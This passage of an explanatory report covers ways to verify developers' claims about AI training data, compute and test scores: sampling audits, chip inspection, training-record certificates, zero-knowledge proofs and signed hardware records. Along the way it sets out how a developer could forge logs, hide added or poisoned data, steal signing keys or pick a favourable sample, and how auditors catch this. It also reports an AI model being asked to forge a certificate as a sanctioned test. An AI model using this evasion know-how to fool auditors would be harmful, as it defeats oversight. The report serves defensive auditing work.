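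| None contains a test question | 1 | 95,000 |

A claim about a share can pass an audit even if some of the sampled documents fail the check. Suppose a developer claims that at least 95% of its documents are licensed, and the true share is 98%. The auditor can keep a running score as in the ballot-polling audit, multiplying it by 0.98/0.95 for each licensed document and by 0.02/0.05 for each unlicensed one. The auditor accepts the claim when the score reaches 20. This takes about 250 documents on average, whether the list contains 100,000 or 100 million. The auditor needs a complete list and a reliable way to tell whether a document is licensed.

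Claims about the amount of computation also have a margin, because a large training run needs many chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes to enforce a limit on training runs by inspecting chips at random. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory about once every ten days, at unpredictable times. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints with the developer's declared runs and look for signs of tampering. Chipmakers would have to build this logging into their chips.

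Suppose the limit on a training run is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a developer with 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips secretly does a run twice that size. The half above the limit would occupy at least 3,800 chips for 30 days, and about 95% of those chips would save a fingerprint during that time. Each inspection would have about a 3.6% chance of finding evidence, so 63 inspections a month would give a 90% chance of catching the run. If the limit were 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the secret run could occupy about one-thirtieth as many chips, and inspectors would need about 2,000 inspections a month.

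The claim "We did no secret training above this limit" allows for small runs that inspectors might miss. Inspectors could not confirm a claim of no secret training at all, since a small enough run might use one chip for an hour. When a claim that something didn't happen has no such limit, the auditor has to check nearly everything, unless a test takes little enough compute to run on every step or document, or some clue shows where to look, as in Xia and colleagues' guided sampling.

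An audit that would probably miss a fault may still deter a developer from cheating. Suppose a cheating developer is caught with probability P, loses L if caught, and gains G otherwise. Cheating then loses money on average when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × G. For ten draws from 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that the loss must be more than 19 times the gain to deter a single false step, but only 1.45 times the gain to deter ten false steps. With a 1% chance of detection, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain. Jin and colleagues think the loss could be very large, because one failed check would permanently destroy a client's trust. This reasoning is more convincing for a company selling routine fine-tuning than for one hiding something that could ruin it, and it assumes that somebody can impose the penalty.

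### What happens when the audit fails

A full hand count, which corrects a wrong election result, is affordable. Hall and colleagues reported a cost of 35 cents a ballot for Marin County. At that rate, counting all 100,000 ballots in Alice's contest would cost $35,000.

The equivalent for a training run is a complete replay, which takes about as much computation as the original training. For the small run, that means another ten hours on eight chips. By the figures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, replaying GPT-3's training on a single H100 at its theoretical top speed would take about ten years, and replaying a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would take about 315 years. An auditor would need a data centre to do this in a reasonable time, and would also need access to all the training data and weights.

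A badly organised replay can take even more computation. When Xia and colleagues had their program check every step of a 100-step run, it replayed 395 steps because it went back to an earlier checkpoint to check each step. Replaying the run once from start to finish would avoid the repetition.

Repairing a fault is also harder than in an election. Auditors who find a misread ballot can correct it without affecting any other ballot. But if step 427 of the small run is false, every later step started from the wrong weights. The developer would have to return to the checkpoint after step 420 and redo the remaining 580 steps. That would fix the run only if the first 420 steps were sound, and the auditors may have checked just a few of them.

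A complete and exact replay produces the model that the developer claimed to have trained. For a client who supplied the data and chose the settings, this corrects the result, much like a hand count. It is less useful to the public if the declared data was the problem. Xia and colleagues ran simulations in which the dataset already contained poisoned examples when the developer committed to it. The audit never detected them, however many steps it sampled, because training on those examples matched the record.

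## Can outsiders confirm which data were used, and that nothing was added?

A developer that publishes a list of its training documents usually wants people to believe that it trained on all of them and nothing else. An auditor of the small run has document 31,207, so they can check whether the developer used it by replaying the step that supposedly did, or by testing whether the model predicts its text unusually well. Checking that the developer added nothing is much harder, because the auditor has no particular document to look for. They have to show that the listed documents explain every change to the weights.

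A training log written after the event cannot confirm which data were used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a developer accused of training on a particular item can construct a log for the same model in which that item never appears, without having planned for this during training.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud defined the problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They call a solution a Proof-of-Training-Data, meaning a set of tests that an honest developer will probably pass and that a developer who names a false dataset will probably fail, even with any forgery that is computationally feasible. Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning only had to stop forgers who used less computation than the original training.

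The developer gives the auditor its checkpoints, its code and the training data in the order it was used. Nobody knows how to prove that the auditor's tests would catch every forgery, so Choi and colleagues tried the tests on particular forgeries. They also accepted that any check that takes much less computation than retraining would almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one by only a few documents.

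The easiest forgery is to claim that training started from the finished weights and never changed them. A more skilled forger can invent or reorder documents so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent both, Choi and colleagues make the developer calculate its random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(last document), r)

where H is a hash function and r is a number the developer chooses, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later changes one comma in one document, the seed changes too, and the checkpoints no longer fit the order that the new seed requires. The scheme does not work for reinforcement learning, where the developer cannot hash all the data in advance because much of it does not exist yet.

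The auditor then needs a cheap way to test whether the checkpoints fit the claimed order. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly overfits to text it has just seen, so it predicts that text better than similar text it has not seen. They measure this as

memorisation of a document = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

In the small run, memorisation of the documents from steps 421 to 430 should jump at the checkpoint saved after step 430, then gradually fade. If the developer invented that checkpoint, there will be no jump. The auditor only has to run the model on a sample of documents, not train it. With a 1% sample, the new tests add about 1.3% to the original run's computation, so the auditor can apply them to every stretch.

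The same effect gives an upper limit on the share of listed documents that the developer skipped. Suppose the auditor picks a cutoff so that 10% of held-out documents show a smaller rise in memorisation. If the developer used every listed document in a stretch of training, perhaps only 2% of them will fall below the cutoff. If it skipped half, the skipped ones will look like held-out documents, so the share below the cutoff will be half of 2% plus half of 10%, or 6%. Dividing 6% by 10% gives an upper limit of 60% on the share skipped. A high limit is a good reason to replay that stretch, though it does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

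Most of the tests used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints.

| What the developer did | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints by blending two real ones | The blended checkpoints had not overfitted to the data they supposedly came from |
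| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the documents in a stretch | The upper limit on the skipped share was higher than for honest training |
| Added 50% more documents of the same kind to a stretch | The weights moved further than expected |
| Added 5% more documents of a different kind (computer code) to a stretch | The weights moved further than expected |

The overfitting test did not detect added data, even when the developer added 50% more, because the auditor did not have the added documents to test. The auditor could notice only that the weights had moved too far, and judging how far they should have moved may require replaying other stretches of training. A developer could offset the extra movement by leaving out some listed documents, but the overfitting test may then show that they are missing.

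The smallest addition in these tests was about 25 million tokens, or 0.28% of the run. That is about 80 times the share of training data that Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up for their smallest models. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches of training, so it cannot rule out a hidden backdoor or a copyrighted book. A developer might also hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate.

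### Recording every step

Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, deals with added data by recording the whole run as it happens. A recording program sits beside the training program on the developer's computer. At each training step:

1. The recorder takes fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. The training program updates the weights, and the recorder takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
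3. The recorder hashes all of this, together with the earlier records, to produce a random number. With a probability of 1%, it repeats the step using the update rule that the developer committed to, and compares the results.
4. The recorder signs the record and adds it to a chain.

The developer must commit to each step's result before learning whether the recorder will check it, as in a Benaloh challenge. Each step has an independent 1% chance of being checked, so the developer cannot use earlier draws to predict later ones.

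An abandoned run counts as a failure. Otherwise, a developer who wanted to falsify 250 steps could restart whenever the recorder caught a falsified step, and would complete a run undetected after about 12 attempts on average.

The chain also has to show that each step began with the weights that the previous step produced. Liu and Sharma needed a fingerprint of the weights that is quick enough to calculate at every step. Suppose one row of a model's weights contains just three numbers, a, b and c, and the recorder stores 2a + 3b + 5c. Changing one weight changes this sum, but the developer could raise a by 3 and lower b by 2 without affecting it. If the recorder also stores a + 4b + 2c, only a change to all three weights can leave both sums the same. In general, if the recorder stores l such sums for a row, a hidden change has to alter at least l + 1 of the row's weights.

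A developer could still hide training data in the update rule, for example by writing the documents into the code. The recorder therefore extracts the compiled version of the rule, measures its size and replays that same version. The recorder does not have to reveal the code to outsiders.

### Asking what was in the data

Once the certificate covers every update, outsiders can check a claim that a document was not used. The recorder hashes every passage of a fixed length in each batch. An outsider then hashes a passage in the same way and either looks for a match (an inclusion query) or confirms that there is none (an exclusion query). In the small run, the outsider could check all 500 test questions this way without reading the 100,000 documents.

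What outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes. If it publishes the training data and the weights, they can check both that particular data were used and that other data were not. If it publishes only the weights, they can check that the questions in a public test were not in the training data. If it offers the model only through an API, they can check neither, because they need the weights to confirm that the certificate belongs to that model. These queries also find only exact matches, so they would miss a test question that was translated or reworded before training, because its hash would be different.

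Liu and Sharma tested Training Witnesses on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. They replaced, added or removed training sequences throughout a run, and the share of attacks they caught closely matched the probabilities they had calculated. When 1% of steps were replayed, the system was nearly certain to detect tampering on the scale that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' method was reasonably fast in the same comparison but could not reliably detect added data. However, it needs only saved checkpoints and a fixed seed, while Training Witnesses needs a special program running throughout training.

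With the recorder running, training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The slowdown was small partly because the recorder could copy data while the GPUs were communicating. The timing tests used at most two GPUs, so they do not measure the slowdown or memory use on a run with thousands. Outsiders can check the certificate on an ordinary processor without loading the whole certificate into memory.

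Detection is nearly certain only when the cheating is spread over many steps. A developer that swaps in different weights during a single step has about a 99% chance of escaping detection. The mathematical guarantee is even weaker for a small change that leaves the stored sums intact, because a replay then compares only one randomly chosen weight directly. Such changes may not help a cheat, though. Liu and Sharma tried to alter how a model with 100 million weights handled chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the fingerprint exposed every attempt they reported.

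The certificate also takes the developer's starting weights as given. Outsiders need to see these weights, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer has not hidden undeclared information in them. This is a serious limitation for fine-tuning, where the starting model may already have been trained on any data. For models trained from scratch, Choi and colleagues propose calculating the seed from the data, which would remove most of the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights.

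### Can the developer tamper with the recorder?

In this scheme, the developer's own machine reruns the chosen steps and outsiders rely on the recorder's signature, whereas in most of the replay schemes described earlier, the auditor reruns the steps on a separate machine. This keeps the training method private, and checking takes little computation, but a developer who stole the signing keys could certify a run that never happened.

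To protect the keys, Liu and Sharma scramble part of the recorder's code so that the developer can run it but, they assume, cannot copy, imitate or alter it. This approach, called white-box cryptography, has a poor record for digital signatures. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 contest in which programmers submitted 97 programs that each hid a key for signing messages. Attackers extracted the key from every program within 35 hours. One team's automated attacks broke 32% of the programs by logging the numbers that the programs passed to a shared arithmetic library.

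When the contest ran again in 2024, one team broke 46 programs, according to the scoreboard published by the organiser, WhibOx (2024). Matching scores indicate that the two best design teams broke each other's strongest entries. Programs that hide keys for AES, an encryption method, have done better, and some survived the 2019 contest. The entries also had to meet limits on size and speed that do not apply to Liu and Sharma's recorder.

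Liu and Sharma tested their protection by asking Kimi K3, an AI model from Moonshot, to forge a certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security audit and do not claim the protection is completely secure. The recorder runs in the same Python environment as the developer's code, and they call its defences against tampering there "best-effort".

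One failed attempt by one AI agent is weak evidence that the protection is secure, particularly since human experts took up to 35 hours to break the contest entries. The protection may be enough to discourage a researcher from exaggerating a result on a public leaderboard, which is one of the uses Liu and Sharma intend. But a large developer with something important to hide could assign a team of specialists to break it over several months. The design also allows a zero-knowledge proof that the recorder ran correctly, which would give a stronger guarantee, but Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for the practical version because it is faster.

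### What outsiders can learn from the model alone

If the developer provides no records, outsiders can still look for signs that a model has seen a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that most such evidence is unsound. A model may predict an article well because it trained on the article, or because the article is easy to predict. Someone would have to retrain the model without the article to find out how often a model that never saw it would do as well.

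Researchers often test whether a model was trained on an article by comparing how well it predicts the article with how well it predicts newer texts it cannot have seen. But a model trained in 2022 may predict an article about 2023 less well simply because the article describes new events. Unpublished drafts are not a safe comparison either, because the model may have seen the published version quoted on other websites.

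Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random markers to data before publishing it. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article and later measure how well the model predicts that number compared with the other possibilities. If the model did not train on the article and nobody copied the number elsewhere, the number has at most a one in a million chance of ranking among the best 1,000 out of a billion. This limits the chance of a false accusation without any information from the developer, but it cannot help with articles that the newspaper has already published.

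Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, take a different approach that does work for existing documents. They produce a list of documents that the model probably saw and limit the average share of wrong entries, without trying to prove that the model saw any particular document.

The method compares each candidate with documents the model is known not to have seen. Suppose there are 999 of these and the model predicts only nine of them at least as well as the candidate. The candidate's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01, which is roughly the chance that an unseen document would be predicted this well. If there are 1,000 candidates and the target is a list with 10% wrong entries, the method can list 50 documents when all 50 have p-values of 0.005 or less. If the model had seen none of the 1,000, only about five would have p-values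 that low by chance, or 10% of the list. The method also estimates how many candidates the model has seen and uses this to make the list longer.

In a test with a target of 5% wrong entries, an average of 4.94% of the entries on the lists were wrong, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. But at a 10% target, the method found only 0.5% to 6% of the documents that the models had trained on, depending on the model and how documents were scored. At a 50% target it found 86% in one test, but half the entries on such a list may be wrong, so it would not be much use in court.

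The guarantee covers the average share of errors in a long list, not any single entry. A document missing from the list may still have been in the training data. The guarantee holds only if the documents known to be unseen resemble the candidates that the model has not seen. Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies if a copyright owner compares old books with new ones.

### Using the order of the data

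Models remember recent training documents better than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a model came from a particular training run. The tester needs at least part of the list of training documents in their original order, such as the Wikipedia articles. The tester measures how well the model predicts each of these documents, then checks whether it predicts later ones better.

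If the original developer shuffled the documents at random and the model is unrelated to that training run, any correlation between the documents' order and the model's predictions is due to chance. The tester can therefore calculate an exact p-value without knowing how the model would have behaved under different training. When the model does come from that run, the correlation is only 0.001 to 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough documents. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about one in 100 million or less.

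They also found what appears to be a false claim about training data. According to the documentation for one widely used Pythia model, its developers trained it on a version of a dataset with duplicates removed. But the model's predictions fit the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a model that shows no relationship may still have come from the run. The test also cannot show that a developer added nothing, because extra documents need not disturb the relationship among the listed ones. An auditor who uses it to check a developer's own claim also needs to know that the order is genuine, because a dishonest developer could sort any set of documents by how well the finished model predicts them and present the result as the training order. Calculating the seed from the data would also prevent this.

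### Harmful data on an honest list

A developer can list all its data truthfully and still train a dangerous model. If some of the listed web pages contain a hidden trigger, Training Witnesses would still certify the run, because it checks which data the developer used, not what the model learned from them.

Some cryptographic schemes instead certify a property of the finished model while keeping the model and its data secret. A developer can still cheat if it learns which examples the audit will use before it commits to its training data or model, because it can then tailor either one to pass. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes. Most either did not specify when the developer learns the audit data or assumed that the training data or the model was trustworthy. Even the schemes that avoid this problem certify only how the model behaves on the audit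 examples.

An accurate record still makes harmful data easier to deal with. Choi and colleagues point out that auditors who know what a model trained on can look for the abilities it is likely to have, such as writing malicious code if the data included examples of it. If someone discovers a trigger on a web page years later, inclusion queries can identify which certified models trained on that exact passage.

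## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware replace replay?

To replay step 427 of the small run, an auditor needs the developer's weights, optimizer state and training batch. Developers have good reason not to share these, because anyone who copies the final weights has the model. Some of the schemes described earlier reduce this problem, such as AFTUNE, which does the replay inside an enclave on the developer's side. A developer could also avoid sharing the data by giving the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that it did the step correctly, or a training record signed by trusted hardware.

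### How a zero-knowledge proof works

In an encrypted election, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a ballot contains a valid vote without revealing the vote. A proof of training does the same for a much longer calculation. The auditor learns that the committed data and settings turn one committed set of weights into another, and learns nothing else about them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, list three properties that the proof needs:

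- Completeness: a developer who did the calculation correctly can produce a proof that the auditor accepts.
- Soundness: a developer who did it incorrectly has only a negligible chance of producing such a proof.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns only that the claim is true.

Soundness comes from random challenges. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the auditor picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3), and tests whether

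A × (B × r) = C × r

The left side comes to (104, 236) and the right side to (104, 239), so C is wrong. A wrong answer passes this test only for a few unlucky choices of r, and the chance of that is at most one in the number of values each random number can take. That number can be extremely large. Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in full takes about 4.4 trillion multiplications, while this test, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 800 million.

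In this example the auditor sees all three matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first commits to them and then proves that the committed numbers pass a similar test. For functions that are awkward to express as simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a published table. A program can calculate the random challenges by hashing the developer's commitments, so anyone can check the finished proof without questioning the developer.

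A proof of this kind covers every operation in a training step. If the developer had to prove all 1,000 steps of the small run, there would be no unchecked step at which it could swap in different weights. Checking the proofs would take the auditor seconds and would be equivalent to a full hand count.

### The cost of proving a training step

The proof has to cover three calculations. The forward pass runs the batch through the model's layers and calculates the loss. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradient. The optimizer update uses the gradient to change the weights. The developer must also prove that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the step began with the weights the previous step produced. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as much harder than proving that a finished model gave a particular answer, which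 involves only a forward pass.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called Kaizen and tests it on a small image network. Liao and colleagues' system, now called VeriLoRA, generates proofs of LoRA fine-tuning, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also presents proofs of LoRA fine-tuning.

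| System | Model | Time to prove one step | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million weights | about 15 minutes for 16 images | 0.1 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (August 2025) | 13 billion weights | 249 seconds for one training example, plus 554 seconds for commitments | under 4 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (October 2025) | size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds for 2,048 tokens | under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |

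The 15-minute figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An early version of the Kaizen paper gave 22 minutes per step. At 15 minutes per step, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. However, each new Kaizen proof covers the whole run so far, so the auditor checks a single 1.36-megabyte file, however long the run was.

These times are not directly comparable, because the systems prove different amounts of work on different hardware. An older system, *zkDL* (2023), took less than a second per step on another network with 10 million weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step. At the speed in the table, VeriLoRA would need about two and a half years on a single chip to prove fine-tuning on the small run's 100,000 documents, one at a time. Splitting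 the work across many chips would take less time, but someone would still have to pay for all the computation.

Part of the reason is that AI chips are built for fast arithmetic on 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because it handles one layer at a time. When Xia and colleagues lengthened the training text from 64 to 2,048 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights, the time for the part of the proof that deals with intermediate results grew from about 7 seconds to 68, while the part for fixed weights still took about 12 seconds.

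All these systems also replace the rounded arithmetic of ordinary training with exact arithmetic on whole numbers. A developer must either train in this unusual way or prove a calculation slightly different from the one its chips performed. Akgül and colleagues' approximations raised their models' perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work of proving a run one step at a time grows with the number of steps. Faster proofs would still have this problem. Liang and colleagues avoid it by proving a score that the finished model achieved, but this does not show how the developer trained the model.

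### Can proofs work for the largest models?

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues examined how rival states could check each other's large AI projects. They estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 500,000 times to training and reveal the model's architecture, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026). For a $100 million training run, that overhead would cost about $50 trillion.

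Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this as a fair description of existing proof systems. They propose a different design, in which the developer commits to the whole run but proves only randomly chosen parts of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
2. At every step, the developer fingerprints six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer and adds the fingerprints to a chain. Devices on the network separately fingerprint the data that passes between machines.
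3. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes the record, and only then reveals the random seed that selects what to check.
4. The developer reruns the selected parts on its own chips and gives the results to a checking program.
5. The program compares the results with the fingerprints and recalculates a random selection of the numbers. Special software then produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes that the program ran correctly and everything matched.

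The auditor receives only the proof, not the weights, the data or the model's design. This method still relies on replay, but the developer does the replaying and the proof shows that it did so honestly.

The checking program verifies the same rounded arithmetic that the chips used, so the developer does not have to train in whole numbers. But the program can't use the shortcut with the random numbers r, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. A × (B × r) and C × r can therefore differ slightly even when C is exactly what the chips should have produced. Instead, the program recalculates individual entries of C. For one matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, it would check 4,605 of about 34 million entries.

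If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 checked entries are right is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. If only one entry is wrong, the chance of finding it is about one in 7,300. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem how small a fault a clever developer could exploit. Replay has the same weakness.

### Which costs are measured and which are estimates

For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a $100 million budget, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the developer's overhead to be about 2% to 10%.

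| Cost | Share of training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the run exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% | measured on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight chips |
| Fingerprinting intermediate numbers | 0.5% to 1.5% | estimate for improved software; a simpler version costs 1.6% to 3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps | under 0.1% | estimate |
| Proving the parts that the auditor selects | about 0.3% | estimate |

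The largest item is the only one based directly on measurements, and it may not hold for bigger runs. The tests spread the model across chips in one way, while developers of very large models usually combine several. For one of these, today's repeatable settings cut communication speed between chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of this loss. The overhead of making training repeatable was also higher in the ReplayAudit tests.

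Proving is cheap in this budget because the auditor requests proof of only a small part of the run. Proving one full step of the 405-billion-weight model would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000, assuming a proving speed that nobody has yet confirmed for this kind of calculation. For a run of 100,000 steps, the suggested audit includes ten full-step proofs, 10,000 checks of a single operation, and 600 checks of one to six layers, for a total of about $326,000.

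If the developer falsified a single step, these checks would probably miss it. Even if all 10,610 checks fell on different steps, they would cover only about 11% of the run, and most would test one operation within a step. Proving 500 full steps would cost $7 million and cover only 0.5% of the run.

The 500,000-fold figure is for proving the training computation with existing methods, while the 2% to 10% figure is for recording the run and proving a small sample. If the design works, it would let an auditor sample a secret training run without seeing the weights, but it would not give the near-certainty of a complete proof.

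The sample can be much smaller for claims with a clear margin. Suppose a developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, so that half the data it used is missing from the committed dataset. Each random check of the input data then has a 50% chance of exposing the fraud, and seven checks have a 99% chance. In general, if the developer used a times the declared amount, the chance that q checks expose it is

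1 − a^(−q)

If the developer used only 10% more data than it declared, the auditor would need 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing a limit on total training computation would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Each step's proof would include a running total of operations, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total passed the limit. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold for total training computation, at 10²⁵ operations, and relies on developers to report when they cross it.

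### What the design does not yet cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they could have a deployable prototype within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on progress with 13 open problems. One they consider especially risky is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Nobody has done this, even for a model with a million weights, and they would have to redesign the system if it proved impossible.

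The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks and send each token to a few of them. For these models, the developer would also have to commit to the choice of networks at every step and prove that it made those choices correctly.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. The developer would have to commit to the random seeds and prove that the model produced the recorded answers with those seeds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with maths and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can score each answer. They also have not worked out how to cover runs spread over several data centres, or traffic between chips inside a single machine.

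Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without warning, and a run of this size might include 100 to 1,000 such errors. An auditor cannot tell from one wrong number whether the chip was faulty or the developer was dishonest, and a developer could try to disguise tampering as a series of faults.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, is more cautious about proofs. In its design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the tentative first choice is to replay random samples on computers with no outside network connection, while small trusted devices control what information leaves. Replaying samples this way would keep the weights secret without new cryptography, but both sides would need to trust the building and the equipment in it. Zero-knowledge proofs are the second choice, "if and when they mature".

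### Records that hardware or a platform signs

Signed training records take far less computation than cryptographic proofs. Aguirre and Millet described an early system, AICert, which the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security demonstrated in July 2024. It uses a trusted platform module, a security chip found in most servers. When the machine starts, the chip records fingerprints of the machine's basic software. AICert then adds fingerprints of the training procedure, the data and the finished weights, and the chip signs the result. Anyone with the data can check that it matches the signed fingerprint.

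Aguirre and Millet call the certificates "irrefutable proof of model provenance", which goes further than their evidence. By their own account, no third party had audited AICert, and nobody had tested how well it stood up to attack. It worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, so it did not yet help developers whose data was secret. It also could not detect poisoned data.

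*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) creates signed records without special hardware. A developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings to a platform, which trains the model, fingerprints the inputs and outputs, and signs a list of them, called an AI bill of materials. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the record.

This added about 0.4 seconds to each job, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The tests used small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card. The platform supports only a few standard kinds of model, and a company training a large language model usually writes its own training code, so it could not use the platform as it stands. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could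 back a full version.

AIBoMGen requires outsiders to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key, and AICert requires them to trust the chip's makers and the cloud provider. A thief who copied the key in either system could sign a false record that looked genuine, so neither is "software independent" as election experts use the term. A zero-knowledge proof is safer in this respect because anyone can check it with a program they wrote themselves, and forging it would require breaking the cryptography or finding a mistake in the proof system.

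A customer who already rents machines from a chip's maker may be willing to trust it, but that is harder for a government that suspects the maker of working for a rival state. Baker and colleagues say that security features built into AI chips could offer the clearest view of how people use the chips, but they list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem and warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

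An auditor who doubts a signed record can test it by replay, but only if it contains enough detail. ReplayAudit fingerprints every step of a job, but AICert and AIBoMGen fingerprint only the inputs and outputs, so an auditor testing their records would have to repeat the entire job.

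## Can a risk-limiting audit be run on an evaluation score?

A test score suits a risk-limiting audit better than a training run does. If a model has to score at least 95%, an auditor can use subtraction to find how many wrong grades it would take to turn a fail into an apparent pass. Nobody can calculate the smallest false step that would matter in a training run. The full check is also more practical for a test score, because running a test usually takes far less computation than training the model.

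The same mathematics applies directly to a test score. Waudby-Smith and colleagues treat an election as a list of numbers, with 1 for each vote for Alice, 0 for each vote for Bob and ½ for each invalid ballot. Alice won if the average is above ½. For a test, the auditor writes 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and checks whether the average is at least 0.95.

Somebody has to set that threshold, preferably before anyone sees the results. A regulator or a customer could do it, or the developer could in its safety policy. Without one, a claim that a model scored exactly 97% has almost no margin, because a single wrong grade makes it false.

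As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a risk-limiting audit of a developer's reported score or of a training run, so the example that follows is invented.

### Auditing a reported 97%

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 9,700 of 10,000 questions correctly, or 97%, and the required score is 95%. The developer has already published a fingerprint that commits it to every question, output and grade.

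If the model really scored below 95%, it got at most 9,499 answers right. The developer must then have overstated more than 200 items by marking wrong answers as right. Each random draw has at least a 2% chance of finding one of them, so the chance of missing them all in 149 draws is at most 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. If the auditor regrades 149 random items and agrees with every grade, the claim passes at a 5% risk limit.

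A smaller lead over the threshold requires a larger sample. If the developer had reported 96%, the auditor would need 299 items. With a reported score of 95.1%, as few as 11 overstated items could make the claim false, and the auditor would need about 2,400 items even when sampling without replacement.

The 5% limit holds only if the developer gets one try. If it secretly made five commitments, for example by listing the questions in different orders, and showed the auditor only the one with the cleanest sample, the chance that a false claim passes would rise from 5% to about 23%. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes registering the commitment with several independent servers under a name agreed beforehand. An honest server refuses a second commitment under the same name, and a public random number that appears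 after registration determines the sample. The auditor also asks the servers what the developer registered, so the developer cannot secretly discard an unfavorable sample. The scheme requires at least one honest server.

The developer reveals only the selected items, so most of a private test stays secret. But Karamuk and colleagues note that sampling the committed items cannot show that the list is complete. If the test is public, the auditor can check the list against the published questions. A private test has no published questions to check against, so the auditor might not notice if the developer dropped 500 questions that the model got wrong.

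### When the auditor finds a wrong grade

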